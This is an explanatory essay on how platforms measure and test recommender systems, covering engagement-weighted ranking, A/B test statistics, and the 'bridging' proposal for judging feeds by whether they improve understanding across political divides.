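# Reading engagement metrics against stated social goals in recommender systems

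## How platforms measure and test a recommender system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising among its uses, and distinguishes it from search, where the user has to type a query first. Companies guide these systems using metrics such as clicks, comments, minutes watched and how many people return the next day. When engineers propose a change, they usually test it on a random group of users and see which metrics change.

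An increase in comments might mean more conversation or more quarrels, so judging whether the change was good requires a goal. That goal may extend well beyond the company's own interests. Researchers have worked out one such goal in some detail. They call it bridging, which means increasing mutual understanding and trust across social divides without removing disagreement. Whether the usual metrics carry any information about a goal like bridging depends on where the metrics come from and what the usual tests can detect.

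### Ranking by predicted actions

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that people on Twitter (now X) write around 400 million new posts a day and that each person reads only a few hundred. To select posts for a user, the system first removes clearly illegal ones, then picks a set of candidates from the rest, then ranks the candidates into a feed with advertisements in between. The candidates can come from accounts the user doesn't follow. *The Missing Link* puts the share of content that comes from friends and followed accounts at 17% on Facebook and 7% on Instagram.

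The ranking step works on predictions. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. A formula called the value function multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a repost × probability of a repost) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

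X describes the final score in its 2026 feed code as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. In 2023 its predecessor, Twitter, released code that included actual weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that one file in that code, taken at face value, made a like worth half a repost and a reply worth 27 reposts. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who found the file, noted that the weights resembled Facebook's own point system.

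Take two posts competing for the top of one user's feed. The probabilities here are invented and the weights are Twitter's.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a lake | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.39 |
| Jibe at a politician | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.025 + 0.02 + 1.35 = 1.395 |

The jibe scores much higher than the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the weight of a reply is lowered from 27 to 1, the photo scores 0.13 and the jibe 0.095. The order flips at a reply weight of about 1.9. The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weights, which people at the company chose, have changed.

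Choosing the weights is hard even for a company that knows what it wants. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that platforms often want the weights that would bring the most people back over the long run but have no agreed way to find them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful, but people who reply a lot differ from people who don't in ways that no one can fully correct for. The real formula also tends to have hundreds more terms.

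### Six classes of metric

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a daylong workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Much of what outsiders know about industry practice comes from this paper and from leaked Facebook documents it cites. The paper sorts what platforms measure into six classes.

| Class | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A user's active choice to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
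| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, like, comment, repost, viewing time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, whoever is viewing it, where high is clearly good or clearly bad | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the whole experience, or about their own attitudes | Satisfaction, well-being, polarization |
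| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" |

The same measurement can serve as a signal or as a metric. A platform can use a post's toxicity score as a signal to rank that post lower, and can average the scores of everything a test group saw in a week as a metric of how the system is doing.

Engagement data appeals to platforms largely because it is abundant and cheap to collect, but a single action is ambiguous. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards show may like the singer, the show or the dress. Surveys give better evidence of the reason, and they go to a random sample of people, whereas a small share of users produces most of the clicks and comments. But a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what it shows, so it trains a model to predict how users would have answered. One platform at the workshop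 put the typical correlation between these predictions and real answers at around 0.2. Survey answers also vary noticeably with wording, as between "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales, hardly anyone gives a rating below four.

Five of the seven platforms said that they already used item-level surveys. That may overstate how common surveys are across the industry, since companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably not typical, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute judges the use of surveys in recommendation to be far from pervasive. User controls are always available, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use any control other than the follow button. Some of those users report or block posts strategically to hurt the other side.

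### Four levels of objective

The complaint that platforms "maximize engagement" can mean at least four things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish by the level at which a metric serves as an objective.

*Topline objectives*, at the highest level, are the aggregate numbers that a whole company or team tries to raise or hold down, such as daily active users, revenue, and the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. *Holdback objectives* are one level below. The company keeps a group of users, called a holdback, on an older or reduced version for months and compares them with everyone else to measure the combined effect of six months or a year of changes. *Launch objectives*, the next level down, are the metrics a company uses to decide whether to release a single change, typically after a test of one or two weeks. The *value function objective*, at the lowest level, consists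 of the predicted clicks and replies in the ranking formula.

Engagement dominates the lower levels and retention dominates the upper ones. Tom Cunningham, the workshop paper's first author, argues in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up substantial engagement to increase it. He notes that most publicly traded platforms report only one non-financial metric each quarter, the number of active users, and says he knows of none that reports total engagement.

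The distinction between levels matters because they sometimes disagree. Facebook once took most of the quality terms out of the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everybody else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and had risen above the comparison group's by three months. A two-week launch test would have given the wrong answer in both cases, judged by the companies' own goal of keeping users.

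Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the workshop paper, spent about four and a half years at Meta. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade a colleague that something bad for this month's metrics will turn out well in two years, especially when nobody really knows what will work that far ahead.

### An A/B test, step by step

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system and compares the results. A video app's engineers could use one to test whether new ranking weights change how long people watch.

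Engineers first assign accounts at random, half to the current version (the control) and half to the new one (the treatment). Each account keeps its version on every visit. Because assignment is random, any differences between the groups at the outset, whether in age, politics, habits or anything else, are due to chance. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes clearly different group sizes, when the groups should be equal, as a good indication of a bug.

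Next the engineers compute the metric for each user, average it within each group and subtract the control average from the treatment average. If users in the control group watch an average of 30.0 minutes a day and those in the treatment group watch 30.4, the estimated effect is 0.4 minutes a day.

The 0.4-minute difference might be due to chance. How large a difference chance can produce depends on how much users vary and how many there are. If the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual users around the average) is σ and each group has n users, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With a standard deviation of 40 minutes and 50,000 users per group, the standard error is about 0.25 minutes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.1 to 0.9 minutes. The interval includes zero, so the engineers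 cannot rule out that the new weights have no effect. With 200,000 users per group, the same difference would have an interval from 0.15 to 0.65 minutes, and they would call it statistically significant.

A company can also check its testing system by running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these tests should still show a "significant" difference by chance. Kohavi and colleagues, then at Microsoft, call A/A tests their most useful tool for finding faults in practical systems.

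The decision to launch a change seldom depends on one metric. In 2013, the team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, described a test of extra links in advertisements. The links had to raise revenue per user without degrading key engagement metrics. A metric that must not worsen beyond a set limit is called a guardrail. The links raised revenue but hurt the user metrics, so the team showed fewer ads per query on average to offset the space the links took up. The revised version brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no measurable harm to users. But only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

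A test also has to be large enough to notice the effect that its designers care about. The probability that it does so, when the effect is real, is its statistical power, and a common standard is 80%. The required size follows from the standard error. To count as significant, an estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true effect δ has to be a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

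n ≈ 16σ²/δ² users in each group.

Stating effects in standard deviations is convenient because it makes σ equal to 1. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations then requires 16/0.0025, or 6,400, users per group. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large, 0.01, requires 25 times as many, or 160,000.

A large platform can easily collect this many clicks, but survey answers are harder to get because only the people who respond count. If one in twenty responds, getting 160,000 answers per group means asking 3.2 million people in each. Running the test longer does not always make the estimate more precise either. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval around the percentage effect did not narrow as a test went on.

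### Why broad outcomes seldom move

Bridging concerns how people regard each other. One standard measure of this is affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the opposing political camp, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which respondents rate their warmth toward a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. A smaller average gap across the sample indicates less affective polarization, although the gap can also shrink because people have cooled toward their own party.

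According to the workshop, changes to ranking typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. If users' thermometer gaps had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, that would be a shift of less than 1.5 points. An ordinary launch test would nearly always miss a change that small, because it lasts two weeks and collects few or no survey answers.

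Larger tests have also failed to detect a change in general well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdback and found no difference. By the rule above, the smallest effect a survey of that size could reliably detect is about 0.018 standard deviations, even with the sample split evenly. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. Companies struggle to shift even satisfaction with their own products, and Facebook's measures of sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions," according to an internal company document.

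This is partly because a feed is one of many influences on how a person feels about the other party, and someone whose Facebook feed becomes calmer may still see angry posts elsewhere. An average can also hide a concentrated effect, since an average shift of 1% across all users might be a shift of 10% in a tenth of them. Narrower outcomes are easier to change. One workshop participant used the phrase "a narrow scope works" to sum up platforms' success in changing how often people report bullying.

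Iyer and Jonathan Stray, two of the paper's co-authors, disagree somewhat about what to conclude from the null results. In the interview with Hendrix, Iyer urged researchers to stop arguing over whether social media as a whole worsens polarization or mental health. He thinks the measures are too insensitive and that people will be tempted to read each null result as evidence that social media does no harm. He would rather researchers work on harassment and misinformation, where ranking changes have measurable effects. Stray wants to keep studying the broad outcomes, and guesses that platforms affect them more than the companies would have people believe and perhaps less than regulators would. Iyer is surely right about small tests, because a null result on polarization from a two-week experiment with a few thousand answers is close to worthless. A null result from a large holdback is more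 useful because it limits how large the effect could have been on those viewers over those months.

### What a test on viewers leaves out

The restriction to "those viewers" is serious because an A/B test assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version another user got. On a social network, the version one user gets can affect another user's outcome, which statisticians call interference.

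A test on a small share of users doesn't measure how publishers would respond if every user got the change. For example, a publisher may have learned that angry headlines reach more people. The platform tests a change that cuts the reach of such headlines by 30%, and applies it to 1% of users. The publisher's total reach falls by 0.3%, which nobody in the newsroom will notice, so the headlines stay the same and users in the test still choose among the same angry material as everyone else. If the platform applied the change to all users, the publisher would lose 30% of its reach and might well start writing differently. That effect could easily be larger than the one the test measures. Iyer recalled publishers telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Cunningham and colleagues caution that publishers report being sensitive to ranking in ways that experiments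 on individual users don't capture.

Ordinary users interfere with each other too. People in the treatment group who see fewer insults may write fewer, including to people in the control group. Both groups then improve, so the difference between them shrinks and the test understates the benefit. Groups can also affect each other through shared data, even without social contact. Musgrave, Han and Gupta, in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, describe this at Amazon, where product rankings draw on past click rates and all versions under test generally share the same click data. Shoppers' clicks under one version therefore affect the results shown under the others. They propose randomizing search queries instead of people.

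A social network can similarly assign whole regions, or whole clusters of friends, to one version. This captures more of the response but leaves fewer units to compare. Forty regions count as only forty units, however many millions of people live in them, and under the sample-size rule a test with so few units can reliably detect only large effects.

### The Bing bug

A test can be large, properly randomized and free of interference, and its result can still mean the opposite of what it seems to. Kohavi and colleagues report a clear example from Bing, where a bug in an experiment caused the search engine to show very poor results to users in the treatment group. Two measures that Bing's executives used to judge progress then rose, distinct queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

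Users couldn't find what they wanted, so they searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which now looked relevant compared with the results. Over a longer period they would presumably have gone to a competitor. According to the paper, if Bing had used these metrics to guide its experiments, it would have deliberately made its search results worse.

Kohavi and colleagues dealt with the problem by taking the query count apart:

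queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The first factor, the number of users, is not a useful metric in an experiment because the design fixes how many users each group has. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous. More queries may mean that people are failing to find an answer, while fewer may mean that they found it quickly or gave up, so Bing wanted the number low only if users had completed their task. The team therefore chose the second factor, sessions per user, as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of the user's experience, since revenue alone would favour filling the site with ads.

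The repair worked because everyone at Bing could agree that a search engine should answer the user's question. That purpose determines whether each of the three factors should rise or fall. A social feed has no comparable question to answer and no point at which the task is done. Someone may open the app five times a day to see friends or to continue an argument with strangers, and sessions per user rises by the same amount in both cases.

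## The bridging proposal: stating the goal before choosing the metrics

Bing's engineers could fix their metrics because they already knew what a search engine was for. In *Bridging Systems*, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn (2023) try to put social platforms in the same position. They first state a social goal in ordinary language, then look for metrics that would show progress toward it.

Their goal is bridging. They call a system bridging to the extent that it increases understanding and trust through what it brings to people's attention, and they want that understanding and trust to make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. The term covers human facilitators and public consultation software as well as recommender systems. A system whose ranking formula has a parameter for weighting bridging against engagement could be significantly bridging at one setting and extremely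 polarizing at another.

People can come to understand each other without agreeing. Suppose a voter who wants less immigration learns that most of her opponents also want some limits. This counts as bridging because she now sees her opponents differently, even though she still wants less immigration. Moving everyone to the political centre does not count as bridging, and neither does simply showing people more posts from the other side.

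With the goal in place, Ovadya and Thorburn require every metric to have a clear normative interpretation. It must be possible to say that higher values mean more success at bridging, or that some combinations of several metrics are better than others. Minutes spent in an app and sessions per user fail this requirement. The gap on the feeling thermometer meets it only when read alongside the rating of the other party, because the gap can also shrink when people like their own party less, which is not progress toward bridging.

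### From votes to signals to metrics

Measuring relations between groups requires a description of who the groups are. Ovadya and Thorburn call this a relation model. It contains people, items (posts, comments or claims) and the relations between them, such as agreement or goodwill.

One common form is a graph, in which each person is a point and a line between two points stands for a friendship, a follow or a reply. Another is an opinion space, in which people with similar views sit close together. Three users voting on three local proposals are enough to make a small one, with +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

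| User | Lower the speed limit | Repair the school roof | Build a car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Carl | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If each row gives a user's coordinates, Ana and Ben are at the same point and Carl is √(2² + 0² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 units away, although all three agree about the roof. Polis is an open-source consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan. It builds a much larger table of this kind, compresses it to two dimensions and sorts the participants into two to five groups. Social media companies already have something similar, since many of their ranking models represent each user as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

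A model like this finds any groups that differ, including ones whose differences don't matter. For example, librarians and people who like fishing may form two clusters, but a platform has no need to reconcile them. Someone therefore has to make a value judgment about which divides are relevant before choosing any metrics.

The next step is to find signals, which are numbers that indicate whether showing an item is likely to help. Some come from patterns of interaction, such as diverse approval, meaning a positive response from people who usually disagree with each other. The distribution of an item's ratings is another such pattern, since a post that gets mostly ones and fives has probably split its audience. Signals can also come from the content, for instance from a classifier that estimates how contemptuous or dehumanizing a post is.

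Surveys can also provide signals. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) proposed that platforms continuously monitor polarization with measures such as the feeling thermometer. A platform could link each answer to the items the user had recently seen and estimate which kinds tend to precede warmer ratings. Ovadya and Thorburn still expect most signals to remain heuristic. There is reason to think the signals correlate with bridging, but working out the causal effect of every post is impractical.

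The simplest way to turn a signal into a metric is to count how often it occurs across the whole system, for example the average number of dehumanizing posts a user sees in a week.

### Relation metrics and bridging metrics

A platform where relations are bad but improving needs a different diagnosis from one where they are good but getting worse. Ovadya and Thorburn therefore separate relation metrics, which measure the quality of relations at a given time, from bridging metrics, which measure whether a system is associated with relations improving or deteriorating. They compare a bridging metric to the derivative of a relation metric with respect to time, as speed is the derivative of position. In practice that means taking two readings:

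bridging metric ≈ (relation metric later − relation metric earlier) / time elapsed

Here are two invented platforms, with dehumanizing posts per user per week as the relation metric.

| Platform | Week 1 | Week 10 | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 |

Platform B still has the better relations in week 10, since lower is better here, but platform A has the better bridging metric.

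The comparison with derivatives does not fit every example in the paper. Ovadya and Thorburn also treat the number of times per week that a user takes part in diverse approval as a bridging metric, although it is a level and not a change, because such exchanges are thought to improve relations. Using the count this way relies on that belief, whereas the change in dehumanizing posts at least measures something that happened to relations.

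Neither number establishes that the platform was responsible. For example, dehumanizing posts may fall because an election has ended. Ovadya and Thorburn define a bridging system by what it causes but a bridging metric by what the system is associated with, and they list the gap between the two as an open problem. A/B tests can close part of this gap, but they are less reliable when users in different test groups affect each other. This interference is especially awkward here because a relation involves at least two people, who may be in different groups.

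### Modularity, worked through

Some relation metrics come straight from the shape of a graph. Modularity is one of the best known. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the total number of links, L is the number of links inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's members, so a link inside the group counts twice. The squared term is the share of links expected inside the group if links formed at random but each person still had as many links as they do now.

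Take six users in two groups of three. Everyone has a link to everyone else in their own group, so each group forms a triangle, and one further link joins the triangles. There are seven links in all. Each group has L = 3 and d = 7, which gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.4286 − 0.25) ≈ 0.357

Now add two more links across the divide, making three. The total rises to nine, L is still 3 and d becomes 9:

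Q = 2 × [3/9 − (9/18)²] = 2 × (0.3333 − 0.25) ≈ 0.167

Modularity has more than halved, but this means the groups have come closer together only if the new links are friendly. If a link means that two users replied to each other this month, the two new links could be offers of help or insults, and Q would be 0.167 either way.

An analyst could count only friendly replies. If the two new exchanges were insults, Q would then stay at 0.357. This is an improvement on 0.167, but Q would be the same if the exchanges had never taken place, so it would not register the hostility. The analyst would also need a metric for hostile links and a classifier good enough to distinguish them from friendly ones.

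Random walk controversy, another measure in the paper, has the same weakness because it doesn't distinguish insults from compliments. The walk starts at a random user, follows one of their links at random, then one of the next user's links, and so on. The usual version continues until the walk reaches a prominent account on either side. Controversy is high if walks seldom cross from one group to the other. In the six-user example, a single step from a random user crosses between the groups with probability 1/9 when one link joins them, and 1/3 when each user has one link across.

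Measures based on balance theory do distinguish friends from enemies. They measure how consistently a network fits rules such as "my friend's friend is my friend" and "my friend's enemy is my enemy." But a society split into two camps, with only friendship inside each camp and only enmity between them, fits these rules perfectly, so a high score would be a poor goal for a bridging platform. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt whether existing polarization measures make suitable targets.

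### Validity, and the case of exposure diversity

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a metric in a particular way for a particular use, so the same count can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, the number of cross-party posts in people's feeds is a good measure of what they saw, but a platform needs further evidence before treating it as a measure of mutual understanding.

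Ovadya and Thorburn use this count, known as exposure diversity, as their main example of poor validity. The metric rests on the idea that people dislike the other side because their feeds seldom show it. A well-meaning platform might reward cross-party exposure, see the metric rise and conclude that it was reducing division, while relations between the two sides got worse.

The evidence for that worry comes mainly from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017 a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They answered ten policy questions, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later the researchers offered a random group within each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month.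 The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Participants did not know in advance what it would post.

To check that people were reading, the researchers paid participants up to $18 more for weekly quizzes on the messages. They also had the account post a picture of an animal twice a day and delete it just before the quiz, then asked participants which animal it was. About 65% of the invited Democrats and 57% of the invited Republicans agreed to follow the account.

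After the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who had not (p = 0.008). Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points more liberal than those who had not, a difference well within chance. A sample of 542 Republicans would normally be too small to detect a shift like theirs, which is about 0.11 standard deviations. Bail and colleagues detected it by adjusting for the answers each person gave before the experiment, which removes most of the variation between people.

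They also estimated larger effects for Republicans who had paid more attention, up to 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every quiz question correctly. That figure is probably too high, because the method appears to attribute the whole effect of the offer to those 53 people, and some of the others must have read at least a few messages.

More importantly, the study is a limited test of bridging because it measured opinions about policy. A Republican can become more conservative without trusting Democrats any less. Bail and colleagues add that they could not identify what caused the shift. It might have been the opposing views, the quantity of political messages, or the fact that nearly all the messages came from elites.

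Later experiments had different results. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, cite the Twitter result alongside a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarization. Jonathan Stray, apparently describing the same experiment, told Hendrix (2021), in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, that the reduction was about one point. Affective polarization in the United States had been rising by about half a point a year, so the experiment reversed roughly two years of that increase. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports "scarce boomerang effects" in its full title.

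The largest test took place during the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but eight measures of their attitudes, including affective polarization, showed no detectable change in either direction.

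Together, the experiments make a general backfire look less likely than the 2018 study alone suggested, but they don't support using exposure diversity as a metric. Greater exposure has been followed by slightly worse attitudes, slightly better ones and no change, so a rise in exposure is very little evidence about relations.

Research on contact between groups may explain the mixed results. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) says that contact reduces prejudice when its quality is right. Cooperation, common goals, equal status and norms that favour contact all help, but few arguments under a news post have any of them. In 2021, Stray suggested combining diversity with civility by showing people the clearest and most courteous arguments from the other side. The 2020 Facebook experiment is mildly discouraging for this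 idea, since it made feeds more diverse and less uncivil with no visible benefit. But it did not select civil posts from the other side, as Stray proposed. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri also argue that experiments of this length measure short-run effects on the average user, while conflict escalates slowly and often through vulnerable people.

### Other ways for a metric to go wrong

A metric that is valid in a small setting can stop being valid in a larger one. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that a post might improve relations when one person sees it but have a quite different effect when 10 million people see it, because they also see each other's reactions. Relations on a platform may also not reflect relations in the wider society. Neighbours who exchange pleasant comments about gardening might still refuse to accept each other's party in government.

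A metric must also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar values when different teams calculate it, when one team calculates it twice in quick succession, or when analysts draw several random samples of users. Ordinary events can disturb this consistency. A political scandal may increase hostility for a week. A survey question may sound harsher in one language than in another, making the answers no longer comparable. Engineers may improve a classifier in the middle of a test. If the old version catches 60% of dehumanizing posts and the new one catches 90%, the reported number rises by half even though what users write hasn't changed.

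A metric that is too noisy to reproduce can't be valid for guiding a system, but a metric can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, a company can track exposure diversity by counting cross-party posts accurately every week and still have no measure of understanding.

A further problem is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people start to optimize it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Ovadya and Thorburn illustrate this with puppy videos. Suppose that 1,000 posts a day win approval from both left and right, and 100 of those are about politics. The platform decides to raise the total and finds that puppy videos are the easiest way to do so. Soon 2,000 posts a day win approval from both sides, but still only 100 are about politics, so the metric has doubled without any improvement in political conversation.

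The count may have been a reasonable indicator before the platform made it a target, because a fairly steady share of the posts that pleased both sides were good-faith political writing. Optimizing for the count changed that share. The platform could respond by counting only political posts, but politicians might then learn to write empty posts that nobody could dislike. Ovadya and Thorburn ask what such "bridging-bait" would look like and leave the question open. They suggest using a broad set of metrics, each covering a different part of the goal, and documenting the reasons for each choice so that others can notice when a metric no longer serves its purpose.

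### Objections to the goal

Even a perfect measure of bridging would not settle whether a platform should pursue it. Bridging might calm people who have good reason to be angry. Conflict has driven many reforms, and the pressure for reform may fade if opponents get along too well.

The usual reply draws on conflict transformation, a tradition in professional peacebuilding. It aims to change how people conduct a conflict, and it treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change. In *Orienting AI Toward Peace*, Stray (2023) quotes an account of people who distrusted the older term "conflict resolution" because they took it to mean getting rid of a conflict in which they had raised legitimate issues. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri distinguish constructive conflict, in which opponents fight over issues and recognize each other's dignity, from destructive conflict, in which they come to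 see each other as enemies. Stray told Hendrix that democracy can be thought of as conflict transformation, because people vote instead of using violence.

This is a good answer to the fear that bridging would suppress disagreement. It is a weaker answer to the claim, which Ovadya and Thorburn mention but do not rebut, that destructive conflict has itself produced reform. A movement against an entrenched injustice may make many people dislike its opponents before anything changes, and this would look like deterioration on a feeling thermometer whether or not the cause is just.

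Some people also think that certain divides should not be bridged, because one side is abhorrent or has no respect for human rights. Ovadya and Thorburn agree that bridging is not always appropriate, and would ideally let the people affected decide where to apply it, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. Hendrix put a version of the objection to Stray, who replied that a democracy needs both justice and peace. Stray granted that racial justice is one of the major issues in American politics. But he said that a little less than half the country has other concerns, and that people who cannot even describe those concerns will find both justice and peace harder to achieve. His argument is persuasive for two large parties that must share a government, but less so for a small violent group, whose opponents can describe its concerns and still reject them.

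Bridging may also be too neutral about what brings people together. If left and right share a prejudice against a minority, a post expressing it could unite them. A metric would show an improvement, particularly if the relation model contains only two groups and the minority is not one of them. Ovadya and Thorburn respond that a platform may need additional constraints on the kinds of bridging it rewards. One such constraint would be a guardrail on hostility toward minorities, but someone has to think of each vulnerable group in advance. Bridging is similarly incomplete where accuracy matters more than goodwill, as in medical information.

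Another objection is that a company has no business steering people's attitudes at all. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that every system that allocates attention influences people, and that existing ones serve far less benevolent aims. Stray describes a balance between the freedom to read and write what one likes and a working democracy. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri add that platforms should reward constructive behaviour whoever it comes from, and should not decide which party to a conflict is right.

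These replies show that leaving the ranking formula alone is not neutral, but they don't show that it is acceptable for a company to set out to change how its users feel about each other, since aiming at an effect is different from causing it as a side effect. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that the question of manipulation is open. They also warn that the technology is dual use, because a company that can identify posts that warm people to their opponents can also identify posts that do the opposite.

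Stray's 2021 proposal lets a platform start more cautiously, by using the feeling thermometer to check whether a new feature makes relations worse, without putting the answers into the ranking formula. He thought ranking on the answers might eventually be necessary, because a system that optimizes for other things could otherwise keep creating conflict as a by-product.

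## Judging several metrics together

A platform that follows Ovadya and Thorburn in using a broad set of metrics will often find that one version of a system scores better on some metrics and worse on others. It then needs a rule for combining the metrics.

Take an invented test. A social platform compares its current ranking, the control, with two new versions, B and C.

| Metric | Version B | Version C |
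|---|---|---|
| Time spent | +1% | −0.5% |
| Comments | +4% | −3% |
| Hostile replies | +6% | −8% |
| Thermometer gap | +0.2 points (−0.6 to 1.0) | −0.4 points (−1.2 to 0.4) |

All changes are relative to the control. Time, comments and hostile replies come from the logs of millions of users, so we assume chance has a negligible effect on those rows. The thermometer gap comes from a survey, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

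### One table, two readings

If the goal is engagement, B is clearly better, because people spend more time and write more comments. Its extra hostile replies even help, since they also count as comments. C does worse on every engagement metric.

If the goal is bridging, the hostile replies favour C, and the thermometer gap weakly favours it too. The intervals for B and C both include zero. Compared directly, C's gap is 0.6 points below B's, but that interval also includes zero (−1.4 to 0.2). If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points, intervals this wide imply about 11,000 answers per group. To detect an effect of 0.4 points reliably, the platform would need 16 × 30²/0.4² = 90,000 answers per group.

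Time and comments have no fixed sign for a bridging goal. For comments, the sign depends on who replies to whom and how. Here are two breakdowns of version C, per 1,000 comments under the control, that both fit the table:

| Type of comment | Control | C, case 1 | C, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, to someone on the same side | 700 | 668 | 700 |
| Civil, to someone on the other side | 200 | 210 | 178 |
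| Hostile | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 970 |

In case 1, opponents have more civil exchanges than before, and the lost comments are mostly chat among allies. In case 2, C has removed 22 civil exchanges between opponents along with 8 hostile comments, which may do more harm than good. The platform can't distinguish the two cases using only the comment total and the hostile count. It may even need to break down the hostile replies, since a sharp reply to an ally who has just insulted an opponent could improve relations.

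### Four decision rules

The simplest rule is *dominance*, which picks a version only if it is better on every metric. B dominates C on time and comments alone. C has the better estimates on hostile replies and the thermometer gap, but it does not dominate B if the rule requires a statistically clear improvement on both. If a company cares about time and hostile replies, neither version dominates, because B is better on time and C on hostile replies. Dominance is attractive because it only requires deciding whether a rise in each metric is good or bad, but it rarely picks a winner when there are many metrics. If ten independent metrics are each equally likely to favour either version, all ten will favour the same one in about one in 500 tests.

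*Guardrails* let a company pursue one metric while limiting the damage to others. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this. In its example, a team wants to raise the minutes of music that people play, and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail so that music doesn't grow at their expense. The team also checks that neither kind of listening has fallen and that the app doesn't crash for more users. It compares the sizes of the two groups to check that the experiment is working properly.

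In the invented test, a platform pursuing bridging might try to reduce hostile replies while letting time spent fall by at most 1%. C meets that limit but would fail if the limit were 0.3%.

Guardrails also differ from deterioration checks in what the data must prove. At Spotify, a change passes a guardrail only if the data rule out a worsening as large as the limit, whereas it fails a deterioration check only if the data show that the metric got worse. Suppose the platform will not accept a rise of more than 0.5 points in the thermometer gap. B fails the guardrail because its interval extends to 1.0, but it passes a deterioration check because a rise of 0.2 could easily be chance. Even a version with an estimated effect of zero would fail the guardrail, since its interval would run from −0.8 to 0.8. With a survey this small, nearly every change would fail the guardrail and almost none would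 fail the deterioration check.

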